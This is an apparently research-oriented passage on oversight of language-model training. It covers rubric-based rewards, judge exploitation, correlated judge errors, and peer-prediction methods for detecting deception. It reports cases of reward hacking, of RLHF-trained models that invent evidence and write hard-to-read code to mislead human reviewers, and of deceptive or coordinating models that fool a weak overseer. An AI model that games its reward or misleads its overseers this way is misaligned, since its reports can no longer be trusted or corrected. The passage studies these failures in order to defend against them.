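*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) applies this argument to training a model that rewrites search queries. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades, and the researchers turned the explanations into four weighted criteria. A judge model scored each criterion as 0, 1 or 2, and the reward combined these scores with an automatic measure of search quality. Rewards differed within 44% of groups, compared with 6.5% for a right-or-wrong reward, and search results improved by up to 6% on one measure and 6.7% on another. But differences in reward are useful only if they reflect quality, since a judge that scored at random would also produce different rewards in nearly every group.

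Surge AI, which supplies human-written training data, has tested expert rubrics on a larger scale. For *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026), experts wrote 10 to 40 criteria for each of 1,000 prompts on tasks such as scheduling and business writing. They tested each criterion by grading an answer themselves, checking that the judge model gave the same grade, and then editing the answer so that the correct verdict changed. One judge model marked a poem as breaking a rule against alliteration because it contained the words "his heart", so the rule's author made it more specific.

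Training a 4B model on these rubrics raised the share of criteria it met on new prompts by 15.5 percentage points, and its scores on two outside benchmarks by 8.4 and 10.1 points. These results show that expert rubrics can train a model well, but they don't show that rubrics work better than an overall score from the same experts. A smaller run in *Autorubric* (2026), which also used criteria curated by experts, raised the average rubric score only from 0.756 to 0.795, and the training score fell in later passes through the data.

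### Ten criteria, six of them guesses

These overseers could judge most of the criteria fairly well. Suppose instead that a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, and the overseer judges four with 90% accuracy and the other six, including whether the conclusion is right, at chance. Answer A meets all four of the criteria the overseer can judge but has a wrong conclusion. Answer B meets two of those four and has the right conclusion. The two answers do equally well on the other five criteria.

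A checkable criterion earns 0.9 points on average if the answer meets it and 0.1 if it doesn't. A criterion judged at chance earns 0.5 either way. The expected scores are

A: 4 × 0.9 + 6 × 0.5 = 6.6

B: 2 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.1 + 6 × 0.5 = 5.0

With independent errors, A wins 79% of the time if a tie counts as half a win. The partial credit is informative about the checkable parts and could show B's author what to improve, but it is misleading about the conclusion. Even a perfect overseer would put A ahead by one point, because the two extra checkable criteria A meets outweigh the conclusion.

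A student trained on these scores gains 0.8 points for each checkable criterion it learns to meet and nothing for correcting its conclusion. At first, the score may still indicate whether the conclusion is correct, since careful answers tend to meet the criteria and reach the right conclusion. Training weakens that connection by rewarding any answer that meets the four criteria, even one produced without careful reasoning. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing what the reward was supposed to measure.

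### Exploiting the judge

Mahmoud and colleagues studied reward hacking in medicine and science in May 2026. They trained a 7B model on rubric scores from either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three newer models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then applied the same rubrics to the same answers. At regular intervals, the researchers counted how many of the criteria for which the 7B model had just started to earn credit were ones where all three panel models rejected that credit.

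| Judge and subject | Criteria wrongly credited before training | Criteria wrongly refused before training | New credits the panel rejected during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 10.3% | 6.8% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 19.8% | 4.4% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | 4.8% | 3.2% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 5.5% | 2.4% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

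The weak judge's seemingly modest errors before training greatly understate the problem, because the student learns to produce the kinds of answers that the judge wrongly credits. In medicine, the model trained with the weak judge reached its best HealthBench score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge kept its gains.

Both judges made similar mistakes. In 36% of the 53,447 wrongly credited cases, the criterion had several requirements and the answer met only some of them. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer never stated, and in the remaining 29% it accepted something related but different, such as a mention of the right topic. Judges like these are easier to exploit than the overseer in the ten-criteria example, who guesses at random on the hard criteria, because a student can easily learn to mention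 the right topic but can't influence a random guess.

The panel is also an imperfect standard. When Mahmoud and colleagues measured the models' agreement with human experts on a scale where 100 is perfect, the panel members scored 79 to 81, the strong judge 80 and the weak judge 75 to 76. The gap between the weak judge and the other models was therefore smaller when measured against human experts than against the panel.

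### Exploiting the rubric

Better judging solved only part of the problem. In medicine, even with the strong judge, the panel of three models using the rubrics preferred the trained model's answers to the untrained model's on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, the same panel preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers were 1.07 points more complete but 0.85 points less accurate and 2.91 points less concise.

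Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this happened because 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, and only 8.6% concerned errors or things to avoid. It is much easier to list the facts a good answer should contain than all the ways an answer could mislead.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) blames adding up points instead. It reports that a 4B model trained with medical rubrics increased its coverage of rubric criteria on HealthBench from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate physician-written criteria for whether the answer gets the main decision right for the patient fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told only that a baby had a fever, the trained model wrote 10,900 characters and failed both physicians' criteria, one of which was not to bury the referral in a long text.

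Before training, the researchers also edited 300 answers to see how the changes affected the reward. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the score by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

### Changing how the points combine

One way to keep easy points from making up for a serious omission is to score criteria in groups. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* divides each checklist into two to five groups and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. Its full method also rewrites each group as a short description with a condition that cancels the credit, such as delaying urgent care.

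| Reward used in training | Physicians' criteria | Rubric coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, with half the maximum length | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, with critical criteria counted three times | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria, in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Groups rewritten, with cancelling conditions | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| One overall score after reading the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |

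Grouping the criteria helped, while shorter answers and heavier weights hardly did. One overall score worked as well as the full method in this test, which agrees with Gunjal and colleagues' finding that a rubric works better as a guide for the judge than as a list of scores to add up. But in science, the full method recovered 7.5 points, while the overall score and plain grouping recovered at most 3.2.

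On the physicians' criteria, even the best version recovered less than two-fifths of the loss relative to the untrained model, so incomplete rubrics may well explain much of the rest, as Mahmoud and colleagues argue. A language model applied these criteria too, and it agreed with physicians' judgments almost as well as an average physician did (0.62 compared with 0.65, where 1 is perfect).

Other methods make more limited changes. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) reduces the credit for a criterion when the answer probably hasn't met that criterion's prerequisites. In the bicarbonate example, an explanation of why the dose is safe should earn little if the dose is wrong. The method worked better than simply adding up the credit or giving none when a prerequisite is unmet. *Judging the Judges* (2026) describes a reward based on several judges that accounts for how much they disagree.

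*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes scoring a random selection of the criteria each time, which makes it harder for a student to rely on any particular one. In the ten-criteria example, random selection would leave A's average at 66% and B's at 50%, because it adds no information about the conclusion.

A trainer can also end the run before the damage becomes serious. Mahmoud and colleagues measured how much more probability the student assigned to certain answers when it could see the rubric. With the weak judge, this difference stopped shrinking at about the time the panel's scores peaked, while the training reward kept rising.

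### Checking the conclusion

The most direct remedy is to check whether the conclusion is right. In Yu and colleagues' method, a model extracts a specific value from the student's answer, such as a number or a time, and a program compares it with the known correct value. The model isn't given the correct value, so it can't copy it. On answers that never stated a conclusion, the scoring model wrongly gave credit 11.5% of the time with the program and 15.1% without it. On answers designed to fool the scoring model, the rates were 18.0% and 21.2%.

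Xie and colleagues keep the reward for the final answer separate from the rubric score. With ordinary rubric rewards, 48.1% of attempts on AIME 2025 got stuck rechecking and rewriting their steps, because the rubric rewarded visible effort. Their method reduced this to 26.5%.

Both approaches depend on known answers. An overseer without them could give the conclusion more weight, but this helps very little near chance. If the overseer is right about the conclusion with probability 1/2 + ε, B overtakes A only when the conclusion's weight exceeds

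0.8/ε

times that of each other criterion. At 75% accuracy a weight of 3.2 is enough, but at 51% it would have to be 80, and the score would consist mostly of noise.

### Vetoes

A veto cancels an answer's reward if the answer has a serious fault, however good the rest of it is. Yu and colleagues set the reward to zero if an answer fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more of them. This veto is part of the method that beat right-or-wrong rewards, so their main results don't show how much it contributed. *CARE* (2026) adds criteria against known forms of reward hacking and gives a score of zero to any answer that violates one. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026), a veto removes any positive reward for an image that shows a known exploit. Avoiding the exploit adds no reward, so the veto doesn't give the model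 a new target to exploit.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested its cancelling conditions separately. Removing most of them lowered the score on the physicians' criteria from 36.8 to 34.5, which is within the variation between training runs.

A weak judgment is more useful as a veto than as a criterion with extra weight. Suppose the overseer in the ten-criteria example gives zero to any answer whose conclusion seems wrong. When they are not vetoed, A averages 7.1 points and B averages 5.5. If the overseer is right about the conclusion with probability q, the expected scores are 7.1(1 − q) for A and 5.5q for B, so B has the higher expected score once q exceeds about 56%. At 51%, A still leads by 3.5 to 2.8.

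## Systematic errors and answers that mislead the overseer

In the ten-criteria example, the overseer guessed whether the conclusion was right. If such guesses are right even slightly more often than chance, their errors average out over enough judgments, but systematic errors don't. Two overseers can have the same accuracy even if one makes mostly random errors and the other mostly systematic ones.

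### Two kinds of case behind one average

Suppose an overseer judges 1,000 answers, of which 500 are routine and 500 involve a tempting misconception. Half the answers of each kind are correct. The overseer is right about 450 of the routine answers but only 60 of the others. The overseer's overall accuracy is therefore 51% (510 of 1,000).

Asking more people with the same misconception slightly lowers accuracy. If nine of them vote and their mistakes are otherwise independent, the majority is right about nearly all the routine answers and wrong about nearly all the answers the misconception affects, so its accuracy falls to about 50%. The votes become informative again once someone can tell which answers are affected.

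| What the trainer knows | Verdicts used | Accuracy of those verdicts | Bits per verdict collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 51% | 0.00029 |
| Which answers are routine, with 80% reliability | 500 | 74% | 0.09 |
| Which answers are routine, with certainty | 500 | 90% | 0.27 |
| The same, and that verdicts on the rest need reversing | 1,000 | 89% | 0.50 |

A flag for misleading cases makes the verdicts about 300 times as informative, even if the flag is wrong one time in five. The overseer's confidence could serve as the flag if it were lower on misleading cases, but people with a misconception are often confident. A sample of trusted answers is safer, as long as it includes both misleading and non-misleading cases.

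*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, from the UK AI Security Institute, looks for a method that works without knowing which questions people get wrong. It assumes only that they are wrong on at most some small share of questions. One AI system argues for a statement, and an opponent may overwrite the human's answers on any questions, up to that share. The first system can win only with an argument that would survive such errors. The method's weakness is in measuring this share, because people may rarely be wrong on the questions they normally encounter, but training could lead the AI systems to ask mostly unusual questions on which people are wrong.

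### What a panel of judges is worth

Trainers often try to make up for unreliable judges by asking several. If φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, a panel of k judges is worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent ones. This never exceeds 1/φ, however large the panel.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers classify how one sentence relates to another, and counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority answer of 100 people. The models' errors had a correlation of 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. When the models were unanimous, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

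Much smaller correlations would make a panel's majority vote unreliable if each reviewer were only slightly better than chance. With φ = 0.01, an unlimited number of reviewers would be equivalent to 100 independent ones. If each were right 51% of the time, the majority would be right only about 58% of the time, by the same approximation as in the earlier table. For the majority to be right 95% of the time, φ would have to be below about 0.00015.

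More capable judges may share more of their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of responses. These three leading models averaged 92% accuracy, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.20 for five small open models that averaged 66%. The correlation between a leading model and a small one was 0.07, so combining the two groups added independent evidence. However, a majority vote of the three leading models was still slightly more accurate than a majority vote of the mixed panel.

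Human errors aren't necessarily independent either. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that annotators' inconsistencies in two human-feedback datasets leaned in particular directions instead of cancelling out. For 18.6% of prompts, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgment of what was harmful.

### When training selects for the overseer's mistakes

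An overseer's accuracy can also fall during training even if the overseer does not change. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, argue that optimising for human approval concentrates a model's remaining mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

For example, suppose a student makes 900 clumsy mistakes and 100 subtle ones. The overseer catches 90% of the clumsy ones and 10% of the subtle ones, or 82% overall. If training eliminates the mistakes the overseer catches, 90 of each kind remain. The overseer is as skilled as before but now catches only half of the mistakes. After another round, 9 clumsy and 81 subtle mistakes remain, and the overseer catches 18%.

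Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave the best-known experimental evidence of this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained 7-billion-parameter models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. In the story task, the model picked one of two answers and argued for it, and people who could read the story had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, computer science and engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests.

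| Task and source of the reward | Change in human approval | People's error rate, before and after training | Wrong answers that people accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, comparisons from Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, the two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

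The models' accuracy barely changed. In the first row, people went from doing slightly better than guessing to doing worse, with only 41.5% of their judgments correct. They also accepted more wrong arguments with complete confidence, so discarding the less confident judgments would not have removed these errors. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and wrote programs that were harder to read. Chatbot Arena is a website where users compare two models' answers.

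Later work has weakened this evidence considerably. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that training cut the stories off so early that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable, and that the reward model didn't see the story at all. Under these conditions, a model can learn to give convincing answers but not correct ones. In a run where the student and the reward model both received the whole story, and the student was a newer model that reasoned before answering, the student's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. With the newer student but without the full stories, accuracy stayed near chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose.

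Chandna and colleagues reran only the Chatbot Arena version and did not repeat the human study. They don't dispute that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead. The original team, in a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, defends the missing story as realistic because people with little time can't check long sources either.

I think the critics are right that the experiment shows little about ordinary training, where the reward model can usually see the relevant material. But the flawed setup closely resembles the near-chance case. A judge without the story couldn't check the answer and could respond only to how persuasive the argument was. The improvement after the repair shows that imperfect feedback doesn't have to produce misleading answers if the judge has access to the evidence.

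*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a related effect in a different setup. Training on feedback raised the share of answers with the highest satisfaction rating to more than 80%. In a test about marketplace products, the training also increased four kinds of misleading language, including unverified claims and statements that are literally true but give a false impression.

### Whether other formats inherit the errors

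Wen and colleagues reduced people's confidence ratings to right-or-wrong judgments and left open whether people giving more detailed feedback would be harder to mislead. No published experiment seems to have tested how verdicts, comparisons, critiques and rubric scores differ when the same people judge the same misleading answers.

The evidence suggests that changing the format alone won't remove a systematic error. The reward model from Chatbot Arena learned from comparisons, yet people's acceptance of wrong answers rose about as much with it as with the other reward model for stories. Neither model was given the story, so this is a weak test of the format. Hossain and colleagues had some AI judges compare two responses directly and others grade them first. On their main dataset, judges with different instructions shared as many errors as judges with the same instructions. Format can still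 affect particular biases. In the earlier experiment by Tripathi and colleagues, assertive or flattering rewrites swayed comparisons more often than scores.

An overseer's written reason can repeat the error in the answer. One person in the story experiment accepted a wrong answer and cited its statistics, which the model had invented. Even when a flaw is checkable, the overseer has to look in the right place to find it. Before training, wrong programs typically failed the first test that a reviewer wrote, but after training, some passed all of the reviewer's three to five tests.

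People may also fail to notice that a recorded comparison isn't the one they made. In an experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), people missed 91% of secretly swapped preferences. Wu also corrupted the labels for several reward models and found that the reward signal halved when between a sixth and a third of labels were wrong. The models' accuracy on pairs, the standard check, hardly changed.

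If a misleading answer distorts the overseer's impression, a critique or rubric score based on that impression will usually be distorted too. But an overseer who recognizes that an answer is misleading may know that it will fool other people, and this knowledge can be used to identify cases where the majority is wrong.

### The surprisingly popular answer

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, probably because they knew it as a large and historic city, but the capital is Harrisburg. People who knew this expected to be in the minority, while those who said yes expected nearly everyone to agree.

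In the proposed method, people therefore give their own answer and predict what share of people will give each answer. The method then selects the answer that is more popular than predicted.

In a simplified model, 95% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, but because it isn't, only 67% do. People know both percentages but not whether Philadelphia is the capital. Before consulting their own memory, they put the odds that it is at 7 to 5. A second question asks whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is. Here 67% say yes, but only 17% would if it weren't, and people initially consider no twice as likely as yes. The predictions below follow from Bayes' rule, with each person's own answer as evidence.

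| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| People who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Average confidence of those who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Average confidence of those who say no | 83% | 83% |
| Share of yes answers predicted by those who say yes | 86% | 50% |
| Share of yes answers predicted by those who say no | 71% | 25% |
| Average prediction | 81% | 42% |
| Answer that is more popular than predicted | No | Yes |

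The two questions have identical votes and confidence levels but opposite correct answers, so no method that uses only votes and confidence could get both right. The predictions distinguish the questions because they always fall between the vote percentages for the two possible situations. Whether the actual vote is above or below the predictions therefore shows which answer is correct.

Across 490 questions on state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the surprisingly popular method made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The art prices are a clear example of systematic error. Art professionals know that few works sell for more than $30,000, and each allows for this when judging an unfamiliar work. A typical professional recognised a $100,000 work as expensive about 30% of the time, but a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. The method corrected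 for this by accepting the higher price with only about 25% of the votes.

*Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) notes that, in theory, surprisingly popular voting lets a large enough crowd find the right answer even if it is less accurate than guessing on average. But the crowd must contain enough evidence to establish the answer, and people must have a reasonable idea of how others will vote. The method fails if the available evidence misleads everyone. Predictions of an even split provide no correction. On the general-knowledge questions, where most predictions were near 50%, errors fell by only 14%.

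*Machine Truth Serum* (Luo and Liu, 2019) adapted the idea to groups of machine-learning classifiers and reported better accuracy than majority voting. In AI oversight, reviewers could judge an answer and predict how other reviewers will judge it. For the 1,000 answers above, this would work only if the few reviewers who recognize the misconception also expect to be outvoted.

### Scoring an answer by what it predicts

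*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) uses predictions to supervise language models. The method is a form of peer prediction, a family of techniques for rewarding honesty in reports that nobody can check. The overseer is a small language model, but it doesn't judge which answer is right.

1. Several models answer the same question.
2. The overseer estimates the probability of one model's exact answer. For guidance, it sees that model's answers to three other questions.
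3. The overseer makes the estimate again after also reading a second model's answer.
4. The second model's answer earns

   log Pr(other answer | this answer) − log Pr(other answer)

5. The procedure repeats for every pair of models, and each answer's score is the total it earns.

An answer gains one bit if it raises the overseer's probability for the other answer from 25% to 50%, and loses one bit if it lowers that probability from 25% to 12.5%. Qiu and colleagues expect honest, informative answers to score higher because someone who understands a problem can often predict where others will go wrong. A less informed answer helps less in predicting a better-informed one.

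To test this, they instructed some copies of a model to answer honestly and others to give false but convincing answers, then measured how well the scores distinguished the two groups. For comparison, the same overseers also rated each answer from 1 to 10. These ratings were worse than guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times the judge's size. The prediction-based score still distinguished the groups when the deceptive model was more than 100 times larger, and in the main experiments it did so better as the size gap grew. Qiu and colleagues suggest that an overseer who can't solve the problem relies more heavily on the answer it reads, which increases both the benefit of an honest answer and the harm of a deceptive one.

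They also used the score for training. They first made an 8-billion-parameter Llama model less accurate by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. A 0.135-billion-parameter model then scored answers from four copies of Llama, one of which had instructions to deceive. Training with DPO on 120,000 pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers recovered most of the lost accuracy. It worked better than training on ratings from either the same small model or a 7-billion-parameter judge, and used no correct answers. However, the training restored abilities the model already had, so the result doesn't show that the score can teach a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before.

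The results are less consistent for correctness than for honesty. This table shows how each kind of score correlated with the correctness of answers from four models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Size of overseer | Prediction-based score | Direct rating |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135B | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.36B | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5B | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1B | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3B | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7B | −0.16 | 0.24 |

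With the 7B overseer, the prediction-based score tended to favour wrong answers. Results also varied by subject. Across topics, Qiu and colleagues found that the correlation between average score and average accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. They recommend testing possible overseers on a few questions with known answers, which is sensible but means the method still relies on some trusted labels.

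### What the incentive theorem covers

Qiu and colleagues also prove that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that no model can expect to score higher by changing its own answers while the others remain honest. The expected score is the mutual information between a model's answer and the other models' answers. Distorting the answer can't increase this mutual information, by the data-processing inequality. No other equilibrium gives any model a higher expected score.

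"Honest" here means that a model reports what it believes, even if that belief is false. If several models share a misconception, their honest answers will repeat it and predict one another well. The correlated errors measured by Kohli and by Hossain and colleagues could therefore receive high scores.

Other equilibria exist. If every model gives the same empty answer to every question, all of them score zero and none can gain by changing alone. If every model always swaps "yes" and "no" and the overseer learns to expect this, the mutual information stays the same, so lying and honesty get the same score.

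The basic theorem assumes a shared prior, meaning that the models and the overseer agree on how likely each combination of answers is. A second theorem allows them to disagree, but it requires many models and overseers drawn from the same population. Let I₀ limit how strongly one answer can indicate another, and let L₀ limit how much two priors can differ. Honesty is then within η of the best possible score, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of answering models and the number of overseers are each at least

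(16(I₀ + L₀)/η) · log( (I₀ + L₀)/η + K/δ )

where K is the number of possible answers. With I₀ = L₀ = 1, η = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and four possible answers, this requires about 1,500 of each. Fewer may be enough in practice, but the training experiment used four answering models and one overseer, so the theorem doesn't explain its success.

Neither theorem rules out coordination between models. When at least two of four models were deceptive, a 7B overseer gave them higher scores than the honest ones. A 0.36B overseer still favoured the honest models when half were deceptive, but gave mixed results when three of the four were. Models with similar training might also make the same misleading claims without coordinating.

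In most of these experiments, the researchers told the models to deceive. As a more realistic test, they also used the story model that Wen and colleagues had trained, and found similar results. The test shows that the score can detect one deceptive model that wasn't told to lie. It doesn't show that ordinary training produces such models, because of the dispute described above over that model's training.

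The overseer was always a language model, which can calculate the probability of a long answer word by word. People can't do this, but they can estimate how many others will say yes, as in the study by Prelec and colleagues. A human version would therefore probably need short answers. For example, a reviewer might read one model's argument and then estimate the chance that a second model reaches the same conclusion.
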